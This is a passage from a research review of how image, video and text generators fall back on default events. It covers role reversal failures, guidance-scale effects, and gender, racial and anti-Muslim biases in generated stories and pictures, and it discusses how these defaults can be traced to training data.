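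A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that the cat is the chaser in 99 out of 100 chases between a cat and a mouse, and that the word order of the prompt "a mouse chasing a cat" multiplies the odds of the requested direction by ten. The odds are then 99 to 10 that the cat chases the mouse, a probability of about 91%. If a mouse chasing a boy and a boy chasing a mouse are equally rare, the same effect of word order gives odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the mouse chasing the boy when the prompt requests it. Only the ratio between the two directions matters in this calculation, although a real model also needs enough examples to draw the scene at all.

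To test the idea, Malakouti and Kovashka replaced one of the two participants in each reversed scene, for instance having the mouse chase a boy or a piece of cheese. The average β was −7.7 for SDXL and −11.8 for DALL-E 3, so the pictures now fitted the prompts better than they fitted the opposite prompts. When the researchers reversed the new scenes, DALL-E 3 still had a β of −9.9, while SDXL's was close to zero. DALL-E 3 could apparently follow either direction when neither was the norm.

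This supports their explanation, but the comparison mixes two kinds of replacement scene. Some are common, such as a dog pulling a sled. In others, only one participant can act, as when a monkey lifts a box. Malakouti and Kovashka also assumed which directions are frequent in the training data rather than counting them.

The scoring is another weakness, because the model that judges the pictures may also be biased towards the usual event. *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. One was given a picture of a dragon stabbing a knight and answered that the knight was stabbing the dragon. A judge with this bias would mark down a correct picture of a mouse chasing a cat, but not one of a mouse chasing a boy, which is the same pattern that RoleBench found. Chasing is also hard to recognise in a still picture, and several vision-language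 models had difficulty with it in *ROLECUE* (2026). In RoleBench, β correlated at only .49 with people's ratings of DALL-E 3's pictures.

Role collapse can't just be the judge's mistake, though, because people see it too. In *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025), people judged pictures from five models on 27 kinds of difficult prompt. One kind reversed a normal relation, as in a unicorn riding a man. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 succeeded on 6.7% of these prompts, and the other three models on 3.3% or none. Flux averaged 51% across all 27 kinds. These results confirm that reversals are hard, but they don't show whether models fail because the requested relation is rare or because its opposite is common.

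Malakouti and Kovashka also trained SDXL on the replacement scenes, which showed mice chasing other things and other characters chasing cats. The model's β for the reversed prompts fell from 23.1 to 7.9, and people preferred the new pictures to the old ones in 69% of comparisons. But the score for the requested event rose only from 56.6 to 57.9. Nearly all of the drop in β came from the score for the usual event, which fell from 79.7 to 65.8. The training seems to have reduced the model's tendency to draw the familiar event more than it improved its ability to draw the unfamiliar one.

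### Whether newer models still fail

The RoleBench models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer systems seem much better at reversing roles. *BRITE* (Tilak, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested five video generators on 100 prompts for implausible scenes, and two people answered yes-or-no questions about each video. Some prompts inverted social roles or norms (a patient diagnoses a doctor), and others changed the flow of time (shattered glass reassembles itself). The table shows the share of questions with the right answer for the three best systems.

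| System | Inverted roles or norms | Altered time |
|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen 4.5 | .89 | .79 |
| Sora 2 | .87 | .70 |
| Veo 3.1 | .83 | .64 |

These scores are somewhat inflated because many questions only cover whether the right characters and setting appear. On questions about the action, the three systems scored .58 to .65 across all kinds of prompt. They probably did better than this on prompts with inverted roles, where the characters scored higher than the action in only 7 to 10 of each system's 25 videos, compared with 20 to 22 of 25 for prompts with altered time.

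Tilak and colleagues' results aren't directly comparable with RoleBench's, because their inverted norms include scenes without role reversal, such as a wedding where everyone wears gym clothes. They also used the companies' consumer apps, which may revise a prompt before generating from it, and made only one video per prompt. Still, it would be wrong to assume that current systems fail at role reversal as often as SDXL did.

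Unusual arrangements remain harder to generate than unusual colours. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used Google's Gemini to make pictures that contradict what people normally see. The researchers accepted 89% of the pictures with an unusual colour, but only 51% with an unusual direction and 39% with an unusual spatial relation. They also rejected pictures that were ambiguous or badly made, so not every rejection means that Gemini produced the familiar version.

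Some models also leave out an event the prompt implies. If somebody in the prompt knocks over a full glass, the picture should show spilled water. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) tested whether pictures include such consequences. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 63.3 out of 100, up from 46.8 for the previous version, while Qwen-Image-2512 scored 20.9. We can't tell from the scores what the unsuccessful pictures showed instead.

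### Videos of an easier prompt

A video model also has to show the event at the right time. In *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, Kang and Zwicker (2026) asked the video model Mochi for a tall sandcastle on a beach and a wave that washes it flat. The video showed a convincing sandcastle, but the wave never came.

Kang and Zwicker compare such a failure with the video of a "default prompt", which is the request without its difficult part. Here the default prompt is "a sandcastle on a beach". For "a snowy beach with waves" it is "a tropical beach with waves", and for "a highway at sunset with no vehicles" it is "a highway at sunset". (The researchers write this text themselves, so it isn't a default of the model.)

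The video they generated from the default prompt for the sandcastle showed the same scene as the failed one. They repeated this with one default prompt from each category they tested. The videos showed the expected default scene in all eight late-event categories and in six of the eight rare-combination categories. In an example from their earlier paper, *DCR* (2026), Mochi produced a sunny beach without snow for both the snowy beach prompt and its ordinary counterpart.

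The resemblance follows partly from how failure was defined. The judge counted a video as a failure when the late event didn't arrive, and a video of the sandcastle prompt without the wave is a video of a sandcastle on a beach. The failed video was otherwise good, which is more informative. Mochi could have produced a distorted wave or a half-collapsed castle, but it produced a normal scene in which nothing happened.

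### Turning up the guidance

Users often respond to such failures by raising the guidance scale, a setting that makes the prompt count for more. In classifier-free guidance, a diffusion model predicts the noise to remove twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without any text, and exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε_none + w (ε_text − ε_none),

where w is the guidance scale. Suppose one number in the prediction is 0.2 without the text and 0.3 with it. At Mochi's normal scale of 4.5, the result is 0.65. At 9, the raised scale in the experiment, it is 1.1.

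Kang and Zwicker tried both scales on three kinds of prompt, with 400 prompts of each kind. The compilers wrote the prompts to provoke failure, so the failure rates are higher than in ordinary use. A failed prompt sometimes works on a second attempt, so the last column shows how many failures were fixed by changing only the seed, measured on 160 prompts of each kind.

| Kind of prompt | Failure rate, normal scale | Failure rate, raised scale | Failures repaired by raising the scale | Failures repaired by a new seed |
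|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare combination (snowy beach) | .472 | .297 | 54% | 33% |
| Negation (no vehicles) | .365 | .407 | 17% | 25% |
| Late event (wave flattens the castle) | .495 | .527 | 33% | 28% |

Raising the scale clearly helped only with rare combinations. For negations, it fixed fewer failures than trying again did. The failure rate for negations rose slightly, but this may be due to chance, because the rise disappeared when Kang and Zwicker repeated the test with the same seeds at both scales. For late events, the raised scale fixed a third of the failures but spoiled 39% of the videos that had been correct, so the failure rate hardly changed.

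### How strongly the model responds to the difficult part

To explain these differences, Kang and Zwicker measured how much the difficult part of a prompt changes the model's prediction. They call this demand:

D = average of ‖ε_text − ε_default‖ / ‖ε_text − ε_none‖,

where ε_default is the prediction for the default prompt, the bars measure the size of a difference, and the average runs over the first quarter of the steps. If D is close to 0, adding the wave to the prompt barely changes the prediction. If it is close to 1, the wave changes the prediction about as much as the whole prompt does.

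For rare combinations and late events, the prompts that failed had lower demand on average than those that succeeded. This fits the idea that the model responds only weakly to the difficult part. Stronger guidance can amplify a weak response to snow until the snow appears, but it can't make a wave arrive at the end of a video because it applies the same scale to every frame. A correction that treats early and late frames differently repaired 51% of the late-event failures.

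Failed negations had higher demand than successful ones. Kang and Zwicker interpret this as a sign that "no vehicles" does affect the prediction, but pushes it towards vehicles. Demand can't confirm this, because it measures the size of a change, not its direction. If stronger guidance kept pushing towards vehicles, failures should also become more common as the scale rises, but they didn't at any of the three raised scales tested. A correction that steers away from the unwanted content repaired half of the failed negations, so direction probably matters, but the explanation is incomplete.

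Demand also helps somewhat in deciding how to fix a rare combination that failed. Raising the scale repaired 65% of the failures with a demand above 0.59, but only 39% of those below it, not much more than a new seed did. The threshold is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 1.14. Demand is a weak predictor of which prompts will fail, as its correlation with failure was never stronger than .35 for any kind of prompt on any of the three models tested.

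The results also depend heavily on the model. On CogVideoX, raising the guidance scale increased the failure rate for rare combinations from .518 to .718 and reduced it for negations from .388 to .255, the opposite of what happened on Mochi. Of the 103 videos of rare combinations that the higher scale spoiled, 33 had no coherent scene. The other 70 showed the common version instead, such as an ordinary sunrise without the requested stars. Stronger guidance can therefore cause this substitution as well as prevent it.

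### Which participant the prompt names first

Even the order of the words can affect who does what. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Order Is Not Layout*, tested nine image models with prompts like "a cat is standing and a dog is standing", which don't say who is on the left. If p is the percentage of pictures with the first-named participant on the left, their score is

|2p − 100|.

An even split scores 0. GPT-Image scored 86.4, meaning it put the first-named participant on the left about 93% of the time. Google's Nano Banana did so about 90% of the time, and SDXL 76%.

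Placing the first-named item on the left is harmless when either arrangement would do, but the models also did this when the scene required the opposite arrangement. On a clock face, for example, the 9 is always to the left of the 3. In 400 tests of this kind, the models were right 80% to 94% of the time when the prompt named the left-hand item first, but only 14% to 28% of the time when it named the right-hand item first.

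The effect on actions was smaller. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues asked the models to edit a picture, for example of a cat on the left and a dog on the right, so that each animal did something different. All eight models that could edit pictures mixed up the actions more often when the right-hand animal came first in the prompt. The largest drop in accuracy was GPT-Image's, from 94.4% to 79.6%, and the smallest was Nano Banana's, from 96.3% to 91.9%. When told only that one animal was sleeping, the models tended to choose the one on the left.

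Image models probably learned from captions to put the first-named participant on the left. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues examined two large collections of web pictures with captions that named two things. Among the pictures they could check, the first-named thing was on the left in 89% of one collection and 87% of the other. They then trained two models, Flux and Qwen-Image, on 2,000 pairs of captions and pictures, in which mirrored pictures kept their original captions. The share of generated pictures with the first-named participant on the left fell from 94% to 74% for Flux and from 96% to 75% for Qwen-Image. Training data can therefore weaken the habit, although this doesn't prove that captions caused it.

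The arrangement seems to be settled very early in denoising. When the researchers swapped the order of the names at Flux's first denoising step, about a quarter of the pictures followed the new order. When they swapped it at the fifth step, only about 2% did. Kang and Zwicker found that on Mochi the gap in demand between failed and successful rare combinations peaked within the first quarter of the steps.

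RoleBench's short prompts always name the actor first, so they can't show how word order and the usual direction of an event interact. A test could compare "one mouse chasing one cat" with "one cat being chased by one mouse". Both describe the same event, but the second names the cat, the usual chaser, first. If the second prompt produces more pictures of the cat chasing the mouse, word order contributes to role collapse.

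## Which default events are biased or harmful?

Defaults about people can insult or exclude them, whereas a lighthouse in half of a model's stories only makes the stories repetitive. A default is biased if it differs systematically between groups of people, or from a reference distribution that suits the purpose. It is harmful if it leaves somebody worse off. A biased default may be harmless, because the difference may be too small or trivial to affect anyone.

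The possible harm depends on which part of the event script the default fills:

| Part of the script | Example of a biased default | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Who appears | Couples are nearly always a man and a woman | Some readers rarely find people like themselves |
| Who acts and who is helped | John tutors Maria, and never the reverse | One group seems capable and another dependent |
| What happens to them | Two Muslims walk into a building and attack people | Readers associate a group with violence |
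| How it ends | The person in need is rescued and grateful | The rescuer gets all the credit |

### Who appears

*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) looked for bias in what models write when the request doesn't mention race, gender or sexual orientation. Five models available in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, wrote 500,000 short texts about scenes at school, at work and in private life. One request was for a story about two "American romantic partners" on a date.

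The researchers estimated the characters' race from their first names, mainly using the records of 27 million Florida voters. The name Sarah, for example, counts as 74.9% White. They then calculated a representation ratio,

R = p / p*,

where p is a group's share of the characters and p* its share of the American population. White people make up about 59% of the population, but they were 71% to 84% of the characters, depending on the model and the kind of scene. Typical ratios for other groups ranged from 0.22, for Middle Eastern and North African characters at work, to 0.66. Fewer than 3% of the stories about couples had anything other than a man and a woman.

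Names are an imperfect guide to race. A Black character called Michael would count as mostly White, and readers may picture the characters differently. But the gaps are large, and the same method found much more variety when one character needed help.

Women were slightly over-represented in these scenes, while in children's stories men and boys usually dominate. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, collected 148,082 simple stories from five models and counted male and female names and other gendered words. Their measure is

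gap = male share − female share.

When the request gave no instructions about the characters, four of the five models used more male words than female ones, with gaps of 0.39 to 0.47 between the two shares. A gap of 0.43 means that about 72% of the gendered words are male. When the request included a personality trait, such as caring or aggressive, the average gap in these four models fell to between 0.15 and 0.28. The fifth model was close to balance with no instructions, but raters gave its stories the lowest marks for quality.

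The imbalance is even greater for talking animals. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a line in which one of seven animals says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a shop. The animal was female in 2.2% of the 23,800 short continuations and male in 40.6%. In the rest, the model wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name.

People also favoured male animals, but less strongly. When 1,327 readers of the online magazine *The Pudding* continued almost the same line, 13.4% made the animal female and 39.8% made it male. Their line always mentioned the river, so the closest comparison is with the models' river stories, where 2.8% of the animals were female and 31.6% were male. Of the animals with a gender, about 8% were female in the models' river stories and 25% in people's stories.

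The evidence for video is older and more limited. In *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models*, Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2025) made ten videos with OpenAI's Sora for each of 12 short prompts. Every nurse and secretary was a woman. When they added "It could be male or female" to a prompt about a chief executive, all ten videos still showed a man, though ten videos are too few to show that Sora never produced a female chief executive. Sora did follow prompts that stated the gender, such as "A male nurse", so it was using a default where the prompt left gender open, not overriding the prompt.

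### Who acts and who is helped

Half of Shieh and colleagues' requests gave one character power over the other or made one need the other's help. For example, an American star student tutors a struggling student, or an American doctor treats a patient. This design lets researchers see who gets which role without interpreting the plot. The table counts some common names in the school stories.

| Name | Star student | Struggling student |
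|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 134 |
| Amari | 1,251 | 2 |

Roughly 18% of the struggling students in these 75,000 stories were called Maria. In one story by Claude 2.0, John tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico, in Spanish. Amari, which the researchers classify as a mostly Black name, is an exception and came only from Google's PaLM 2.

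The 15 work settings included scenes of aid and medical care. Across all 15, John was in the more powerful role 9,659 times and the weaker one 2,872 times. The counts were 333 and 4,087 for Maria, 1 and 154 for Jamal, and 0 and 490 for Priya. In one story, a social worker called Sara arranges food deliveries for Jamal, a father of three who has lost his job.

These counts are more informative than the study's most striking ratio, which is that Claude 2.0 was 1,308.6 times as likely to make a Latino boy the struggling student as the star. When a group almost never appears in one role, a few extra stories can change such a ratio greatly.

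The wording of the requests may have contributed to the pattern, because they described the star student or the doctor as "American" but not the other character. This contrast could make a model more likely to write the struggling student as someone from abroad, which would explain the many stories about newcomers and language barriers. It wouldn't explain why the American was so rarely called Maria or Jamal. Repeating the test without the word "American", or with it applied to the other character, would show how much of the effect depends on the word.

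In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) found that in one small Llama model's two-character healthcare stories, anxiety was more characteristic of women and supporting a friend more characteristic of men. They tested a great many associations at the usual 5% significance level, so some of those they found are probably due to chance.

A request for a bedtime story can specify the listener's gender but leave the hero open. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models for stories for a son or a daughter, varying the narrator (12 roles, such as a grandmother) and the family's country of origin (35 countries). The study kept 62,873 of 67,200 planned stories and used word lists to compare agency (such as achieving and taking charge) with communion (warmth and relationships).

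Stories for sons had 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words than stories for daughters. Words for assertiveness were 18.9% more frequent in stories for sons, and words for sociability were 14.4% less frequent. With results pooled across models, stories for sons had more agency words and fewer communion words for every narrator and every country. The difference in agency words was close to zero for families from the Philippines and largest for families from Iran. Career words were more than twice as frequent in stories for sons, but there were only 320 of them in the whole collection.

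*He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026) reports a similar division in four chatbots' responses to 112 story prompts, with men given plans and ambitions and women given emotions and caregiving. It is a newspaper op-ed, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

### Pictures that have to choose

A sequence of pictures usually has to assign roles that a single picture can sometimes leave open. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) used 140 prompts, each describing two people without making clear which one has a certain trait or problem. For instance, a truck driver and an optometrist are supposed to help with an event, and one of them fails to. Six models drew each situation as a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. The researchers recorded whether each result followed a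 stereotype, reversed it or stayed neutral.

Across four commercial models, 25.9% of the photos followed the stereotype. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Park and colleagues conclude that comics reveal biases that don't appear in photos. The explanation may be more complicated, based on the results for GPT-Image-2 with English prompts. The middle column shows the remainder after subtracting the two published shares.

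| Format | Follows the stereotype | Reverses it | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 18% | 15% | 68% |
| Storyboard | 29% | 36% | 35% |
| Comic | 40% | 43% | 16% |

As neutral pictures became rarer, reversed stereotypes increased more than stereotypes did. The comic format forced the model to show who had failed, but didn't make it show the stereotyped person failing more often than the other one. Calculated from the published shares, the English totals across all four models were almost equal, with 113 comics that followed the stereotype and 109 that reversed it. Results for Korean prompts leaned somewhat towards stereotypes, with 124 comics that followed them and 91 that reversed them.

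Biases in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall results. For example, a model might consistently portray truck drivers as incompetent but reverse the stereotype about blind people. The results for each kind of prompt would therefore be more informative than the total.

The two open models, Flux and SDXL, were neutral in 93.6% of cases, but mainly because they often failed to draw what the prompt described, so their low bias scores are not evidence of fairness.

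### What happens to them

The best-known harmful default is GPT-3's tendency to add violence to stories about Muslims. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had the model continue "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations contained words related to violence. For Christians, the figure was about 15. The violent events varied in setting and weapon, so GPT-3 wasn't just copying a few headlines.

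The continuations remained violent even when the opening said that the two Muslims had come to a mosque to worship peacefully. Putting "Muslims are hard-working" before the original opening reduced the share of violent continuations to about 20%. This and other positive descriptions also tended to change the subject. For example, many stories were about money after "Muslims are luxurious".

The count of 66 is probably too high because the list of violent words included "shot". In one published example, written after the sentence about luxury, the men order "two shots of vodka". However, the same list was used for Christians, so false matches like this are unlikely to explain the difference.

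The Muslim characters in a violent story also aren't necessarily the attackers. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) reports that in 27% of a newer GPT-3's violent continuations, readers found that the characters from the prompt were not the perpetrators. If the same were true of the original 66, about 48 would show Muslims committing violence, still far more than the total for Christians.

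In that newer model, only about 3% of the continuations about Muslims were violent, and none of those about Christians or Hindus. But Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, found that violent continuations became several times as frequent when the prompt used common names associated with a religion instead of naming the religion. They also found a much stronger bias in ChatGPT with either kind of prompt. A test with one famous sentence can therefore miss a bias that another wording brings out. These results concern models from 2022 and 2023 and don't show how often today's models do the same.

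Some stereotyped events are flattering. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people from 15 combinations of race and gender. They looked for words significantly more common in descriptions of one group than in descriptions of the groups that American texts tend to treat as the norm, White people and men. In a smaller set of stories, the words that distinguished White and male characters were bland, such as "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian characters tended to mention martial arts, and stories about women of colour included words such as "determined" and "worked hard".

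Each of these stories could be inspiring, but when they are the default, a White man can simply go to the shop while a Black woman has to overcome something. Cheng and colleagues also cite research that links the "Strong Black Woman" ideal with psychological distress.

Two groups can fail equally often in generated stories but for different reasons. In Park and colleagues' pictures, the truck driver let people down because of confusion or incompetence, while the optometrist was too busy. In a video of the same scene, Google's Veo 3.1 added canned laughter after the truck driver failed. These are examples rather than counts, but they show why a study that records only who failed would miss part of the bias.

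### How it ends

Default endings tend to be pleasant. In Pan and colleagues' two-character stories, people mostly cooperated, supported each other or settled their disagreements. The researchers therefore also asked for stories about conflict and discouraged happy resolutions. In those stories, the traits associated with Asian and Black characters included struggling to communicate and facing racial scrutiny much more often.

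The prompt asked for trouble, so the presence of trouble isn't evidence of bias, but a different kind of trouble for each group would be. The results on this are mixed. The number of traits associated specifically with women rose from 277 to 524, but the number for Asian characters fell slightly, from 684 to 674. All three models in the study were fairly small.

Some cheerful endings look like attempts to avoid offence. In one of Park and colleagues' comics, an unfriendly Christian neighbour makes up with a Buddhist one. In another, a man did not get a job "not only because of his facial tattoos", which still makes the tattoos part of the reason.

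A happy ending can also depend on one character doing everything. In the story about Jamal, his family gets food and keeps its electricity, and he thanks Sara for her persistence. This is fine as a single story, but if characters called Jamal are nearly always the ones saying thank you, readers rarely see them solve their own or anyone else's problems.

### What word counts miss

Many of these results come from counting words, which can't distinguish "Lena rescued Tom" from "Tom rescued Lena". Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't identify which character did what. A model could have a gap of zero and still make all its leaders men and all its gossips women.

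Muthukumarana and colleagues had three people compare 50 pairs of stories, each with one story for a son and one for a daughter, and the three agreed well with one another. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.67 with the difference in communion words, but only 0.25 with the difference in agency words, and that second correlation could plausibly be zero. The finding that sons' stories contain more agency words is therefore solid, but there is much weaker support for the claim that the characters in those stories do more in the plot.

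Random mistakes in a word list are more likely to hide a difference between groups than to create a false one, because they affect both groups. Systematic mistakes, however, can create a false difference. Suppose that models call boys "bold leaders" but describe girls climbing the tower and fighting the dragon without using such words. The word list would then give boys a higher agency score, although the girls do as much or more.

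Word lists can also include terms that aren't specific to the group. Cheng and colleagues used a list of stereotypes about Black Americans and found more matches in GPT-3.5's descriptions of White people than in those of Black people, because "tall" and "athletic" were common in both. None of the phrases about resilience matched the list.

A better method is to record who has the problem, who solves it and who gets the credit. Shieh and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by putting the roles in the request and recording only the names. It isn't yet safe to have another model do the coding. In the bedtime study, a recent OpenAI model rated the same 50 pairs and showed limited agreement with people (weighted kappas of 0.18 to 0.36).

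### Whether neutral wording hides people

Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral wording, such as calling a bear "it", can remove women and girls from stories while leaving many male characters. They therefore don't count a story as a success just because it stereotypes no one. The table shows their results, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of animals with a gender |
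|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People (river only) | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

In the river stories, the models used neutral wording more often than people did, but it didn't replace both genders equally. The female share was 79% lower than in people's stories, while the male share was only 21% lower.

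The comparison between models supports it less. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model but also had the highest share of females among animals with a gender. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and made almost two thirds of its animals male. It had hardly any female animals, so making it more neutral would probably not have reduced their number much.

"It" is also an ordinary way to refer to an animal in English, and people wrote neutral continuations almost half the time. Finkley and colleagues speculate that developers encouraged neutrality to counter known biases. Some readers may prefer an animal without a gender because any child can identify with it. The neutral wording rarely seems to be a way of acknowledging non-binary people, though, as only two of the 23,800 stories used "they" for a single animal.

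Researchers should therefore put neutral outputs in a separate category rather than automatically count them as fair. They can also change the request so that the model has to fill the slot. Park and colleagues did this with comics. Fewer of the comics than the photos were neutral, so the comics revealed choices that the photos had left open. Their English results show that these choices don't necessarily follow the stereotype.

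### Which comparison is fair

Shieh and colleagues compared the characters in their generated stories with the American population. This comparison makes sense for pictures or texts that are meant to represent reality, and it prevents researchers from choosing the answer they like. But a model that matched the population would repeat existing inequalities. If one group of students struggles more at school, population figures would justify casting that group as the struggling student more often. Shieh and colleagues object that such stories blame the character's background or personality for problems that have wider social causes.

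Nor are there any population figures for talking bears or for the heroes of bedtime stories.

Comparing outputs with published text shows whether the model exaggerates what people have already written. Finkley and colleagues cite research showing that female human characters became more common in children's books during the 20th century, while female animals did not. A model that matched those books would pass this test even if most of its animal characters were male. Published text therefore helps to find where a bias came from, but it is a poor standard for deciding whether that bias is acceptable.

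A variation on this is to ask people to respond to the same prompt. This controls for the wording, but the answers depend on who takes part. *The Pudding*'s readers don't represent everyone who writes stories, and they have stereotypes too. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, people's descriptions contained a wider range of stereotypes about Black Americans than the models'. The models used a higher proportion of stereotyped words, but only flattering ones.

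Masoudian and colleagues compared their stories with an ideal of equal numbers of male and female mentions. The main argument for using an ideal is that an invented character has no true gender, so when a user hasn't specified the hero's gender, the developer can choose a fair distribution without misrepresenting anyone.

Choosing the ideal is the hard part. A target of half male and half female leaves out non-binary characters. For race, the target could be equal numbers for every group or the makeup of a particular country. The ideal should apply to a large set of stories rather than to each one, since a story about two brothers isn't biased just because it lacks a sister.

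For open slots in fiction, the most convincing ideal is that changing an irrelevant detail shouldn't change the kind of role the model offers. A son and a daughter should have the same chance of hearing about a brave hero, for example, but nobody has to decide how many heroes should be brave. Muthukumarana and colleagues adopt a principle of this kind, which could also apply to who tutors whom. However, a model that gave every child the same sexist story would satisfy it, so researchers would still need to check the content of the stories.

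For a picture of a typical hospital ward, population figures from the right country are still the better reference.

### From a difference to a harm

The bedtime stories show that a statistical difference can be far from a harm. A 150-word story contained, on average, about 4.8 agency words if it was for a daughter and 5.2 if it was for a son. No parent would notice this in a single story. But the difference doesn't average out over many stories, and all 15 models with enough data leaned in the same direction, so switching to another chatbot wouldn't remove it.

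Whether it affects children is unknown. Muthukumarana and colleagues state that their results don't establish psychological harm or show that models are more biased than human storytellers. They also point out that the listener and the hero may have different genders, so a daughter might hear a story about a caring boy.

Shieh and colleagues cite psychological research to argue that such texts can harm readers. Names and pronouns can call up stereotypes, and people do worse at a task after being reminded of a negative stereotype about their group, an effect psychologists call stereotype threat. But the study analysed texts and didn't test readers, and psychologists disagree about how large and reliable stereotype threat is. Park and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2025 case study by Sim and colleagues, which concluded that gender-biased pictures from image generators can affect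 people's implicit bias.

Some people would say that if a company's product regularly offers sons more adventurous roles than daughters, it treats them unequally, whether or not anyone can measure an effect. This position is reasonable, but it makes the quality of the comparison more important, because the difference is then the only evidence. A gap in word counts that barely shows up in readers' judgements is weak evidence of unequal treatment, while thousands of stories in which Maria needs help and John provides it are much stronger.

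The severity of the event matters too. Someone who asks for a story about two Muslims and gets a shooting has been insulted, and we don't need an experiment to recognise that. For milder defaults, the main unknown is how much they affect readers. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a month of stories with either a model's usual roles or the same roles shuffled between groups, then describe two new characters and ask them which one is more likely to need help.

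## Can a default be traced to the training data?

A default can sometimes be traced to the training data, but the evidence is often weaker than it looks. Suppose that 75% of the doctors in a model's stories are men, as are 75% of the doctors in its training text. The text may have caused the default, but post-training could also have produced it, and the match would then be a coincidence.

Data caused a default if the model would have filled the slot differently with different data. The table lists five kinds of evidence for this, from weakest to strongest.

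| Evidence | What researchers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Matching counts | Search the data for the favoured event | The model could have learned it there |
| Correlation | Compare rates in the data and the output for many items | The output follows the same pattern as the data |
| Data attribution | Estimate which documents made an output more likely | Which documents are worth testing |
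| Stage comparison | Give the same requests to the model before and after each training stage | When the default appeared |
| Retraining | Add or remove data and train again | Whether that data changes the default |

### Counts and correlations

Anyone with access to the training data can count matches for a default, as Hamilton and Mimno did when they searched OLMo 3's data for lighthouses. But a count can understate the data's influence. Developers often repeat text that they consider high-quality, so a story that appears once in a dataset may appear several times in training. A default with few matches may also still come from the data, because a model can generalise from text that uses other words.

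Comparing many items at once makes a coincidence less likely. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared Dolma, the public pretraining data of the OLMo 7B model, with the model's output, looking at how often men and women appear in different occupations. The frequencies in the data and the output were strongly correlated for the base model. For the instruction-tuned versions, the bias varied with the text generation settings.

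In every occupation, the base model also mentioned women less often than the data did. A correlation doesn't reveal such a gap. If women are 80% of nurses, 60% of teachers and 20% of engineers in the data, and 40%, 30% and 10% in the output, the correlation is perfect even though the model halved every share.

A more basic problem with correlations of this kind is that OLMo's output would probably also correlate with text it never saw, because nurses are mostly women and engineers mostly men in almost any large collection of English text. Researchers could check this by repeating the calculation with another model's training data. If the correlation is just as high, it shows that OLMo learned a common pattern, but not which documents the pattern came from.

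### The bias amplification paradox

Some models seem to exaggerate the biases in their training data, even though they are trained to fit that data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that much of this apparent exaggeration came from an unfair comparison.

They studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion, an image model trained on captioned pictures from a public collection called LAION. For each occupation, they generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

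A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but 10% of those in the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. The average amplification across occupations and prompts was 12.57 percentage points.

However, about 60% of the training captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts didn't. People seem to mention gender more when it is unusual for the job (a form of reporting bias). Captions stated the gender for 68% of the female mechanics but 30% of the male ones. Captions that don't mention gender therefore tend to go with pictures of the usual gender. Women were 40% of the engineers whose captions stated a gender and 10% of the rest. They were also 10% of the engineers the model generated.

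Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts:

| Training captions in the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 |
| Those closest to the prompt in wording | 6.76 |
| Those closest in wording and without gender words | 4.35 |

With the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure slightly understates amplification, because many of the captions state the gender and the model nearly always followed them. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points.

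Some amplification remains unexplained. The average in the last row of the table covers a range from 1.11 points for the prompt about a face to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of" somebody. Part of the remaining amplification may come from CLIP, the separate model that encodes the user's text for Stable Diffusion, whose training data isn't public. CLIP also judged the gender of the people in the pictures, so its mistakes could affect the results.

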